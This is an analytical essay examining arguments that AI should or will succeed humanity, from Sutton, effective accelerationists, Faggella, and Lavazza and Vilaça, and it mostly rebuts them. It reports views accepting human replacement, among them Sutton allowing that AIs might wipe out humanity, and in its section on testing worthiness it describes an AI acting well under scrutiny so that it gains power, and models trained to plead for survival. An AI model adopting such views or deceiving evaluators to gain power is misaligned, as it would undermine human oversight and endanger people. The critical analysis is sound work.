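Richard Sutton thinks AI will succeed humanity whatever people choose and that they should welcome it, whereas Derek Shiller thinks people ought to choose replacement because of the good it would do. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, is a founder of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. In July 2023 he gave a talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession". According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that month that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession".

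### The four-step argument

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession was inevitable, and gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
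4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to AI-augmented humans, which is at most control succession. His argument doesn't support experiential succession, because in it he doesn't address whether AIs will be conscious or whether humans will survive. His conclusion would also be true if the only successors were people with computers in their brains, an outcome that many people who fear replacement by machines would accept.

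Sutton called the four steps "clear and sure to happen", but small doubts about each one add up. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 per cent. Sutton was more cautious in an earlier set of slides, *Creating Human-level AI*, where he put the chance that human-level AI would ever arrive at about 90 per cent, since humanity might destroy itself first.

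Step 1 is true, but it makes a lasting ban on AI unlikely rather than impossible. Even without a world government, countries have phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. Stopping superintelligence would require agreement only among the countries able to build it. That would still be much harder than banning cloning because, as Sutton points out in his slides, AI is worth far more to whoever has it.

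Sutton's campaigning suggests that he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes a speech in Edmonton in which he criticised calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals. He would have less reason to argue against a pause if he thought none could work, though he might still think that a failed attempt would do harm.

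Step 2 will probably come true eventually, but Sutton does not think it has happened yet. In May 2026 he described OaK, a design in which an agent sets itself problems and learns from its own experience, much as a baby does with a box of toys. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have it yet". The main obstacle is that neural networks tend to forget old things, or lose the ability to learn new ones, as they keep learning. The argument could hold without this step, because developers already build very capable systems without understanding how they work, and might reach superintelligence the same way.

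Step 3 seems the strongest. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and computers have neither limit. There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. Programs went straight past it in chess and Go. In his slides, Sutton extended the trend of the time and expected a computer world champion in Go in 2025, but a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016. The main doubt is whether people might choose to stop, which is again a question about step 1.

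Step 4 is the weakest. Heads of government are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries, and a brilliant mathematician usually has less power than a mediocre general, because power also depends on money, armies and the loyalty of other people. Sutton could reply that the difference in intelligence between the mathematician and the general is tiny, and that we should compare humans with chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on what humans decide. This reply is reasonable if AIs pursue their own goals. But if a superintelligent AI did what its owner wanted, the owner would gain the power. Step 4 therefore also has to assume that AIs will want power for themselves or that people will give it to them.

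Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 panel on which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Sutton that the historical record contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to believe, since humans wiped out the moa, a giant flightless bird, within a few centuries of reaching New Zealand. But rats have also wiped out island birds, so intelligence doesn't fully explain these extinctions.

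Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance, which is in some tension with step 4. He seems to expect humans to lose their leading position without losing everything. He writes in his slides that conventional humans will "inevitably" be less important. But in 2026 an interviewer asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded, and he answered, "I don't think that's true at all" (Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

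### From replicators to designed things

Sutton welcomes succession partly because of how he sees cosmic history. He told Patel that the universe has had four great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents can produce an intelligent child while knowing nothing about neurons. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways. In the age Sutton sees beginning, AIs would design other AIs and might never need to replicate.

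The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Sutton wants an AI that starts with almost no knowledge of the world and learns the rest from experience. He thinks its core might fit into about five pages of code, which its designers would understand. But after twenty years of experience, they might understand what the AI had learned no better than parents understand a grown-up daughter. Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that intelligent robots would be easy to copy and that each copy could go on learning from where the last one had got to, which sounds a lot like replication.

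Even if the age of design is a major transition, it need not be a good one. More than two billion years ago, microbes began filling the air with oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the life at the time. We benefit from that change because we breathe oxygen, but our benefit would not have given the organisms alive then a reason to help it along, even if they had been able to choose.

Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, objects that people like Sutton treat humanity as expendable while also giving it a vital cosmic role as the stepping stone to something better. These claims are consistent, because something can be vital at one stage and expendable later, as scaffolding is to a building. But Landymore also asks why any of this should be a cosmic imperative. That is harder to answer, because Sutton invites us to take "the point of view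 of the universe" and, as far as we know, the universe has no point of view.

### Would inevitability make replacement acceptable?

In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton writes that we can view AI as a major stage in cosmic history that is bound to come, "in which case it should be embraced". According to a summary in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he drew the same conclusion in a Shanghai speech, going through his four steps and then calling on people to embrace AI with courage and pride.

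The sentence predicts what will happen, then recommends an attitude to it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. To get from his prediction to his recommendation, Sutton would need another premise, such as that we should embrace whatever is inevitable.

Death is a counterexample to that premise. Everyone alive today will presumably die, but a doctor should not stop treating a woman of forty because she will die eventually, and someone who murders a man of ninety cannot defend himself by saying the man had little time left. One reader of the founding notes of effective accelerationism made a similar point about cancer. If a doctor refused to treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that the nutrients in her body return to the soil, you would not be persuaded,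 even if the doctor described the nitrogen cycle correctly.

If succession were certain, it would be pointless to put all our effort into stopping it, just as a patient with a few days left may do better to see her family than to try another drug. But people could still try to affect when it happened and what the AIs were like. A handover in the year 3000 to AIs that look after humans and a massacre in 2035 would both count as succession. Sutton accepts that there could be good and bad outcomes, so even he doesn't think that inevitability determines how we should feel about every version.

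Sutton's case is also harder to make because superintelligence, unlike death, will arrive only if people keep working on it. Calling it inevitable is a prediction about what developers, including Sutton, will do. If ten factories pour poison into a river, and the poison from any nine is enough to kill all the fish, each owner can truthfully say that the fish will die whatever he does. That doesn't make the poisoning acceptable, and the owners could stop it by acting together.

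Sutton has other reasons for approval. He says humans have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, so building an intelligent machine would be a great scientific success. That seems right, but it is a reason to be proud of the discovery, not of whatever the machine does next. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s could have been fed up with the tsar and still wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

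Sutton also warned against feeling entitled to the future because "we are here first", and added that most people already have no say over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He is right that coming first does not give humans a permanent claim to everything, but wanting to stay alive is a much smaller claim than wanting to run the universe. And people with no influence over their rulers still benefit from having rulers who need air and food too.

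Sutton's most important point to Patel about approval was that change should be voluntary. But if nobody speaks for humanity, as he argues in his first step, nobody can consent to succession on its behalf, and surveys of American opinion suggest that a great many people would refuse if asked. It is difficult to see how Sutton could say both that succession will happen because humanity cannot make a collective decision and that it will be voluntary.

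### The child with an off switch

Sutton told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. This choice concerns only our attitude. It would not settle Moravec's question of whether AIs really are our descendants, or change how they behaved. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

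In the 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", which Slashdot excerpts, Sutton compared AI to a child to argue against attempts to control it. "When you have a child," he asked, would you want a button that could turn them off if they did the wrong thing? Most parents would be appalled, mainly because a child is a moral patient and the button would kill them. But we don't know that an AI is a moral patient, and its developer could switch it back on.

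Parents also don't need a button to stop their child, because they are stronger than the child for many years. By the time the child grows up, courts, police and other adults can deal with anything seriously wrong. A closer comparison to advanced AI would be a three-year-old who might soon be stronger than every army in the world. The parents could reasonably want some way to stop that child, and the neighbours would certainly want one too.

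Patel suggested a more modest version of the comparison. He said parents should not plan for their son to be president, but they can try to raise him to be honest and to refuse to take part in anything harmful. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values. Patel said he didn't think so, but that we can still give our children a good education. His answer seems right, because two families can disagree about religion and politics and still teach their children not to hit people.

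Sutton makes a stronger argument in his slides, that controlling AIs would be slavery, which is wrong and tends to backfire. He thinks if we make superintelligent slaves, we will have superintelligent adversaries. But he defines a slave as someone who works for another against their will, so an AI that wanted to help people would not be one. We might still feel uneasy about creating a being that wants to serve. If an AI were forced to give up its own aims, Sutton's warning would be a good one, but it would be at least as strong a reason not to build that AI as to set it free.

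The comparison with children also fits badly with the idea of a next step. Panickssery writes in *Why I am not a successionist* that she values her children regardless of whether they can have grandchildren. Most parents would say the same. Someone who valued humanity in this way would not think it had served its purpose once AI existed.

When the essay's writer, David Price, asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said it would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back" and it could become much better without them. He didn't say that this condition holds, but his answer shows that he would accept even a violent end to humanity in some circumstances. That goes further than Shiller, who defends only a peaceful end, and it conflicts with Sutton's own wish for change to be voluntary. To know whether the condition holds, we would have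 to know what makes one universe better than another. Sutton talks about humans being "the most interesting part", but does not say what makes something interesting, or to whom.

### Effective accelerationism

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) look for an answer in physics. It began in 2022 as an online movement in favour of developing AI and other technology as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted under the name Based Beff Jezos. The name is a play on effective altruism, many of whose members want AI development to slow down.

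In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the idea that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. They think this explains why life exists and why it reproduces, since more organisms use up energy faster. Intelligence helps organisms find energy, and markets help civilisations find it, so they regard capitalism as a form of intelligence. They conclude that we should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow and not letting governments hold it back.

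Effective accelerationists also want many people to try many things, citing a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that the average fitness of a population rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. This is a sensible argument for letting thousands of small companies compete, because when one fails the others carry on, but it works much less well for superintelligence. Natural selection improves a population by removing the failures and leaving the rest, so it would not help if a single failed experiment killed everyone.

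According to the notes, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The substrate is the material a mind runs on, which for humans is living cells. Some members, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists and believe that consciousness will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. These views offer no reason to save biological humans if machines would do better without them, though they don't call for humans to die. Someone who accepted these views would have few grounds to object to experiential succession.

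The notes reply to two worries about this. The first is that the machines might not be conscious. The notes answer that unconscious intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but support this only with the suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough. If the notes are wrong, the policy could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing. The second worry is about letting a new kind of being branch off from us at all. The notes respond that humans would never have evolved if every species had feared such branching. That may be true, but a new branch does not have to replace the old one. Humans and chimpanzees descend from the same ancestors, and both still exist.

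People disagree about what the movement's members want. One reader of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* complained that the article spent too long on what critics thought Verdon believed, and recommended his own notes instead. In Vox, Sigal Samuel interprets e/acc as favouring advanced AI "even at the expense of humanity".

The views of the movement's wealthy supporters are harder to tell. Vox reports that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. Sam Altman told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". None of these remarks is about human survival. An investor could like e/acc because it opposes regulation and never have thought about whether intelligence should remain biological. But funding the movement may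 still help advance its aims, even if the investor hasn't considered them.

### What the physics shows

The physics comes from Jeremy England, who studies how matter behaves when an outside source of energy keeps driving it. His idea, which he calls dissipative adaptation, builds on a result from 1999 by Gavin Crooks. Crooks compared the probability that a process happens with the probability that the same process happens in reverse. In suitable units, and with *S* standing for the entropy that the process releases into its surroundings:

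*P(forward) / P(reverse) = e<sup>S</sup>*

When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction warms the table slightly. For the reverse to happen, the table's atoms would have to push the ball back to its starting speed. Crooks's result explains why we never see this. The ball releases so much entropy as it stops that the reverse is almost infinitely unlikely.

We can use the same result to compare two outcomes, A and B, that start from the same state:

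*P(A) / P(B) = [P(A in reverse) / P(B in reverse)] × e<sup>S<sub>A</sub> − S<sub>B</sub></sup>*

If A releases 10 more units of entropy than B, the last term multiplies A's relative chance by about 22,000. E/acc relies on this term. But the outcome also depends on how easily each process can run backwards. If A is a million times less likely to reverse than B, then A is about 45 times less likely to happen than B, even though it releases more entropy. England's full equation averages over the many ways atoms can be arranged, but entropy release alone still doesn't determine which process is more likely.

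*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no mistake in England's derivation, but argues that it predicts very little about life. Applying it to a whole planet would require knowing how likely various chemical reactions were to reverse, which would mean doing all the chemistry anyway. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth and turns it into heat just as reliably, yet nothing lives there. England himself cautioned in 2015 that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

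A bigger problem with applying the theory to the whole universe is that England's equation describes systems that receive energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun. As far as we know, nothing outside the universe supplies it with energy.

Even if the universe did favour entropy, life would be a poor way to produce it. Black holes contain vastly more entropy than all the stars and planets. The same essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and moves a black hole to stop it merging with another near an inhabited system. Preventing that one merger would avoid more entropy than the civilisation could produce in many billions of years, so if the will of the universe were to increase entropy, it would have been better to let the inhabitants die.

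The essay also objects to the step from "is" to "ought". Nature killed a large share of infants for most of human history, and we don't think doctors were wrong to interfere. And if we can choose whether to help the universe along, the preference attributed to it can't be a law like gravity, which operates without a movement to promote it.

### Cosmic measures and their absurd maxima

The writer L Rudolf L objects more generally to theories of this kind. People who want to justify replacing humans often claim that what really makes humans valuable is some abstract quantity, such as complexity, which AI could have more of. L Rudolf L asks what the universe would look like with as much of that quantity as possible, and finds that the answer is always absurd.

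Mathematicians often measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description needed to reproduce something exactly. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because "a million zeros" describes it completely. A novel of the same length has more. A million random digits have the most, because they contain no pattern and the shortest description is roughly the digits themselves. So a universe with the greatest possible complexity would be full of random noise, without any people, machines or novels.

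Entropy is also a poor quantity to maximize, because it is highest when everything has spread out into a thin gas. Negative entropy is highest when everything is motionless at absolute zero. L Rudolf L suspects that intelligence seems more promising only because nobody has defined it precisely, and that a precise definition would have a silly maximum too. Dan Faggella's term "potentia" is another attempt to name the quantity that matters.

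One cleverer measure is how much computing it takes to produce something from its shortest description. Both the zeros and the random digits score low, because a computer can print them almost immediately. But the result of a huge, pointless calculation might score highest, and a galaxy that contained nothing else would not be worth dying for.

This shows that anyone who proposes a measure should check which outcome would score highest on it before using it to judge humanity, though it does not prove that every measure will fail. The objection is also less damaging to e/acc than it first seems, because the notes mention turning energy into "utility" and growing civilisation, as well as entropy. But they don't define utility, so we can't tell what a universe with the most of it would contain. The objection is to maximising any single quantity, so it applies to human-centred theories as well.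 If total human pleasure were all that mattered, the best future might be a warehouse of people on drips who felt wonderful and never did anything.

For that reason it doesn't refute every kind of successionism. People can prefer one thing to another without maximising anything, as they do when they choose friends. Suppose that fifty years from now a childless woman has known an AI for most of her life. She finds it kinder and wiser than she is, and wants it to inherit her house and carry on her work. She hasn't appealed to entropy or the point of view of the universe. If many people felt the same way and decided not to have children, humans might gradually disappear for ordinary reasons.

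This is a good reply, though it supports less than most successionists want. Many of us have friends we consider better people than ourselves, and we don't conclude that we should make way for them. The woman could leave her house to the AI while her neighbours had children. Her preference is a reason for her own choice but gives her no authority over theirs. We would also want to know that the AI hadn't manipulated her, which could be hard to establish if it was much cleverer than she was.

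L Rudolf L would rather people defended humanity without any theory of what the universe needs. On this view, you may protect yourself and your descendants simply because they are yours, even if someone has proved that something else would be better. But a developer who wants to build a successor can defend their own goals in the same way, and so could the successor if it has goals. The obvious answer is that you may defend what is yours but not take what belongs to others. That would rule out a violent takeover, but it would not stop AIs from peacefully buying humans out.

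## Proposals that accept only certain successors

Sutton and the effective accelerationists say little about which AIs should take over from humanity. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, would accept only an AI that met certain conditions as humanity's successor. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça are more cautious and would prepare artificial successors only as a precaution, in case humans could no longer survive.

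### What makes a successor worthy

Sutner and Ajao, who interviewed Faggella for a technology podcast, report that he defines a "worthy successor" as something that exceeds all of humanity in abilities, intelligence, chances of survival "and (subsequently) moral value". "Subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities, but it might not. A paperclip maximizer that had defeated every army on Earth would be more capable than humanity and better at surviving, but it might feel nothing.

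Faggella therefore also asks for two traits, which he discussed with Wright (2026) in *AI After Us*. A worthy successor must be conscious and autopoietic. Biologists call living things autopoietic because they continually rebuild themselves, but Faggella uses the word more broadly, for the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Requiring consciousness rules out the paperclip maximizer, while requiring autopoiesis rules out a machine that relives one blissful afternoon forever.

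Both traits are connected with an idea Faggella takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that everything strives to go on existing. Faggella uses Spinoza's Latin word *potentia*, meaning power, for all the abilities that help a living thing do this. Examples include a snail's shell and a jay's memory of where it hid its acorns. Humans added language and vaccines. Faggella wants potentia to keep growing far beyond us because he thinks new powers make new kinds of value possible. Potentia is another cosmic measure, so L Rudolf L's question about absurd maxima applies to it too, though requiring consciousness at least excludes a galaxy of indestructible machines with no inner life.

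### Why Faggella expects human rule to end

Faggella explained his reasons to Koetsier in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*. He suspects that humans must "attenuate", or fade out, because everything before us has. He also doubts that we would have anything to contribute alongside computers the size of planets, just as goldfinches and woodlice have no say in our criminal law or sewers. He also does not want humans to stay in charge for ever, because he presumes that there is as much richness above us as there is between the first amino acids and us.

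Not everything that came before us has disappeared, since bacteria have lived for more than three billion years alongside the organisms that evolved from them. The comparison with goldfinches is better, but it shows only that humans might be bad at running a superintelligent society. A man with severe dementia can't help plan the sewers either, but we still appoint someone to make sure the plans don't harm him.

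Faggella hopes, at most, for charity from a superintelligence. It might upload people into a "sugar cube of compute", where they would experience a trillion years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time, until it found a more productive use for the hardware. That ending is odd, because a being with planets full of computers would lose almost nothing by leaving the cube running, much as Shiller's artificial beings would lose little by sparing a token human population. If it switched the cube off anyway, we might doubt that it was a worthy successor.

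Faggella wants countries to coordinate before they build powerful AI. He told Koetsier that a worthy successor will not come automatically, and that if countries race to build AI as fast as possible, the first powerful system may have little value. But he told Sutner and Ajao that he doesn't expect humans to have much control over how they fade out, which makes it less clear what coordination could achieve.

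### The symposia in San Francisco and New York

In June 2025 Faggella invited guests to a $30 million mansion in San Francisco to discuss what should come after humanity. Tangermann's *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* describes the event, based on Wired's report. Faggella said that the guests included founders of AI companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. Faggella was describing his own party, and his description doesn't show what the guests believed.

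Some speakers suggested that AI could find universal values that humans have never noticed. Others wanted developers to teach machines to pursue "the good", because humans might otherwise enslave a being that can suffer. Faggella told Wired that people at the big AI companies know AGI will probably end humanity but have no incentive to discuss it. He said the event was, "if anything", an advocacy group for slowing AI down to make sure it was going in the right direction.

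The New York symposium followed in September 2025 at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox, whose reporter could name only the main speakers, the audience also included people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. One of the main speakers, the former congressman Brad Carson, was the dissenter whom Faggella called brave for entering the room. Carson wanted AI to remain a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella's talk, which got loud applause, presented this kind of loyalty to humanity as tying our moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes".

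The guests also disagreed among themselves. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then control its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company said he was fine with no humans surviving, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

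Two unnamed people at a party are little evidence of how common such views are, but neither was applying Faggella's conditions. An AI could learn from everything humans have written and still not be conscious, and the biologist would let AI direct its own evolution before anyone knew what it would become.

### How could anyone check?

A handover to a superintelligence would probably be irreversible, so people would have to establish beforehand that the superintelligence was worthy. Its behaviour would be poor evidence, because a developer can train a model on thousands of wise and compassionate answers, just as researchers in an earlier experiment trained models to plead for their survival. Companies can also produce this behaviour without intending to deceive anyone, because they train models partly on which answers people like, and people like answers that sound wise and compassionate.

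The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem when it affects tests of consciousness. To avoid it, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed that developers keep an AI away from everything people have written about consciousness, then see whether it came up with ideas such as an afterlife or swapping bodies by itself. This is a sensible idea, but the leading models have already been trained on an enormous amount of writing about consciousness, and removing every trace of the subject from human writing would be very hard because it comes up so often, including in novels.

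Testing an AI's character is harder still, because the test has to show how it would behave when nobody could stop it. An AI given a simulated city to govern might realise that the city was a simulation. Giving it real power, first over a village, then a region, then a country, would be a better test. But an AI that secretly wanted the planet for something else would also run the village well, in order to be given the region.

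Even a fairly accurate test could mislead us if worthy AIs are rare. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 AIs we might build would be worthy, and that 9 of those 10 pass a test, but so do 5 per cent of the rest, or about 50. An AI that passes has a 9 in 59 chance of being worthy, or about 15 per cent. Passing a second test of the same accuracy would raise the chance to 77 per cent, and a third to 98 per cent. This works only if the tests make their mistakes independently, and an AI that had learned to please its judges would probably pass all three.

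The judges might also be persuaded to accept an unworthy successor. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, people debated either another person or GPT-4, which was already an old model. When GPT-4 was given a few personal facts about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64 per cent of the debates that had a clear winner. A candidate for running the world would be far better at persuasion. It might convince us by being clever even if it were unworthy, so our being convinced would be nearly useless as evidence of its worth.

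Affection could have the same effect as argument. When OpenAI retired its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back within days. Judges who had spent years working with a candidate could become just as attached to it. The judges could refuse to talk to it and rely on studies of its internal workings. But researchers can't yet reliably identify a model's motives from such studies, and they increasingly use other AIs to help conduct them.

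Finally, the judges would disagree about what they were looking for. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, Faggella has asked dozens of people what a worthy successor would be like. His interview with the British cosmologist Martin Rees is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". The philosopher David Pearce, interviewed in September 2026, measures good and bad by pleasure and pain, and thinks our main duty is to end suffering throughout the living world. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence", so he presumably would not accept any current system as a worthy successor.

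Suppose the judges had to choose between two conscious AIs. One would fill the galaxy with gentle, contented minds that never discovered anything new. The other would keep inventing new sciences and new kinds of experience, but some of the minds it created would suffer terribly. Pearce would have a strong reason to choose the first, and Faggella the second, because it has much more autopoiesis. More testing wouldn't settle this, since the judges could know everything about both AIs and still disagree. It would then matter a great deal who had the authority to choose.

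Faggella's comparison with goldfinches makes these problems worse for his proposal. If we are to a worthy successor as goldfinches are to us, we can no more assess one than a goldfinch can tell a good judge from a corrupt one. And if the successor is valuable mainly because it will find values we have never imagined, we may not be able to tell its discoveries from its mistakes. The best reply is that we could still make some judgments. A goldfinch can't evaluate a town council but can tell when someone has cut down its tree. Similarly, we could reject an AI that lied to us or hurt people, even if we couldn't rank the ones that remained.

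Someone who is sure that successors would be better than humans still has a strong reason to wait. In 2003 Nick Bostrom estimated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of losing humanity's future by one percentage point would justify delaying space settlement by more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. By the same reasoning, a successionist would lose almost nothing by spending a few centuries checking.

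### Which process should shape the future

Faggella could accept most of these difficulties and say they support his position. He distinguishes between the future people want and how they want to get there, and sets out the possibilities in a grid. The table shows where he placed himself and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Roman Yampolskiy, when he spoke to Koetsier.

| | Nothing goes beyond humans | AI extends what humans can do | Intelligence goes far beyond humans |
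|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict government control** | Yampolskiy, close to the next column | | |
| **International cooperation** | | Bengio | Faggella |
| **No restrictions** | | | Accelerationists |

Faggella describes Bengio as open to something beyond humanity eventually, but only gradually and with concern for the people alive now. Faggella said it might make sense to hold that position himself for a while. He says his friend Yampolskiy thinks that value beyond humanity doesn't count, and that what matters is for Yampolskiy's children and their descendants to carry on. Faggella and Yampolskiy disagree strongly about what the long-term future should be.

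People who disagree about whether humans or AIs should eventually rule could still agree about what to do next year. Wood and Chace, in *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*, describe Faggella's prediction that the public will one day see one political question as the most important: whether to create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, under what conditions. Asking only whether humans or AIs should rule is cruder, because either could come to power in good ways or terrible ones. Human rule might mean a dictator with an army of obedient machines. AI rule might follow two centuries of public debate or a rushed race between two companies to release a product. Someone who cares about the process can oppose both the dictator and the race without deciding who should be in charge in the year 3000.

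If nobody can verify that an AI is worthy, then "no handover unless the AI is worthy" means no handover for now. Yampolskiy and Carson could both support that, although Carson would prefer a permanent ban.

The weak point in Faggella's proposal is his belief that humans will fade out soon after AGI whatever they do. An AI with a 15 per cent chance of being a worthy successor looks like a terrible bet if humans can keep control, but a good one if the alternative is an AI with a 1 per cent chance. So how strict his conditions are in practice depends on how much time he thinks is left, and the companies building AI have an interest in persuading him that there is little.

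### Artificial heirs as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça set a condition on the circumstances of replacement as well as on the successors. In their reply to the philosopher Walter Glannon (2024), they explain that their original article considered an Earth that had become completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. Runaway climate change might do this, and they also have in mind a pandemic that nobody could contain. They regard human extinction as a tragedy and do not want to bring it about.

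The heirs would be AIs made of silicon, but they would think in a human-like way and care about human-like things. Developers would give an AI as much human knowledge as possible and train it to have the dispositions typical of human beings, rather than upload people, which Lavazza and Vilaça consider difficult. Today's models already go some way towards this, though a model can imitate how grieving people behave without being disposed to grieve.

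The plan would work better after a pandemic, which would leave power stations standing, than after an asteroid impact, which might destroy the successors along with everyone else. The successors would also have to repair themselves without human help, and making computer chips currently takes mines, chemical plants and factories on several continents. The plan would therefore require keeping something close to a complete robot economy in reserve.

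Someone would also have to decide when humanity was extinct. Suppose a pandemic kills almost everyone, but 5,000 people survive on remote islands and in submarines. If the heirs concluded that no humans were left and began using the land for their own purposes, they could prevent the survivors from rebuilding the population. The plan should therefore require the heirs to search for survivors for a long time and to help any they find.

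### Would preparing heirs weaken the effort to survive?

In a commentary on the original article, the philosopher Alexandre Erler discusses the worry that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too readily, because the money and talent used to prepare heirs could be used to prevent the disaster instead. Erler also thinks there is a good reply to this worry. We can't be sure of preventing every disaster, so it might be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case.

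Whether the plan is worth its cost depends on how valuable the heirs' future would be and how dangerous the heirs would be to build. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, giving an expected value of 90. The same budget could pay for any of the options in this table, which uses invented figures.

| What the money buys | Chance of human extinction | Average value if humans die out | Expected value |
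|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 9% | 0 | 91 |
| Heirs that are safe to build | 10% | 25 | 92.5 |
| Heirs that are somewhat dangerous to build | 12% | 25 | 91 |

If our future is worth 100, the heirs are worth 25 on average, because they have a 50 per cent chance of working and their future would be half as good as ours. If they are safe, building them is a better use of resources than prevention. But that advantage disappears if building them adds just two percentage points to the risk of extinction. AIs that could run a civilisation without us would be among the most powerful ever built, so the added risk might be higher than that.

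People might also try less hard to survive if they knew that machines would succeed them. Owners with fire insurance can become careless about fires because the insurance pays for the damage. Life insurance has much less of this effect because the person who dies doesn't collect, and artificial successors are more like life insurance. I doubt many people would care less about a pandemic because machines would survive it. The greater danger is that AI companies would use the plan to justify work they already wanted to do.

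Creating AI heirs as insurance against human extinction is least reliable if AI itself is what kills us. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of heirs, if it were ready in time, might hold off a rogue superintelligence. Erler answers that heirs strong enough to do this could presumably have stopped it from killing humans, so we would not need the insurance. Lavazza and Vilaça also point out that a rogue AI might have no interest in stopping the heirs from taking over. That is possible, but the plan would then depend on the rogue AI choosing to leave the heirs alone.

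Lavazza and Vilaça even suggest that the AI that killed us might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this unlikely and borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone cancer so that it can run more experiments. Its makers designed it as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the human-like qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

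### Successors that feel nothing

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels in which nobody was conscious, and called it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society without anyone wanting it. Suppose conscious digital minds compete for work, and one of them saves money by handing its arithmetic, then its planning, then its negotiations to simple programs. Its rivals have to do the same to keep up. If the simple programs feel nothing and eventually do everything, the pressure to cut costs will have eliminated consciousness.

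Lavazza and Vilaça allow that their heirs might not be conscious, and Erler asks what value such a future could still have. He first raises the possibility that some of us could survive human extinction as machines with no experiences. On one well-known theory, a person survives as long as there is a strong enough chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires. If beliefs and desires are defined only by what they cause their holder to do, an unconscious machine could have them, and so might continue a particular person's life. It would need more than the dispositions typical of human beings, since those would not connect it with anyone in particular.

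Survival of that kind might even be good for us if some good things don't depend on conscious experience. Many philosophers think that knowledge, achievement and getting what we want are good in themselves, and an unconscious machine might have all three.

Erler doubts that these goods are worth much without any experience. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant at chess or the piano. We might write a novel in that state, but no one, including us, would ever consciously read it. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which advance science and art forever with no conscious being to notice. Few people would pay much to create that world.

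The examples are persuasive, though they don't prove that such a world would be worth nothing. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore compared a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. Someone who agrees with Moore could find a little value in the machines' unread novels, but it would be strange to think that value made up for losing everyone who could have read them.

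### What researchers know about AI consciousness

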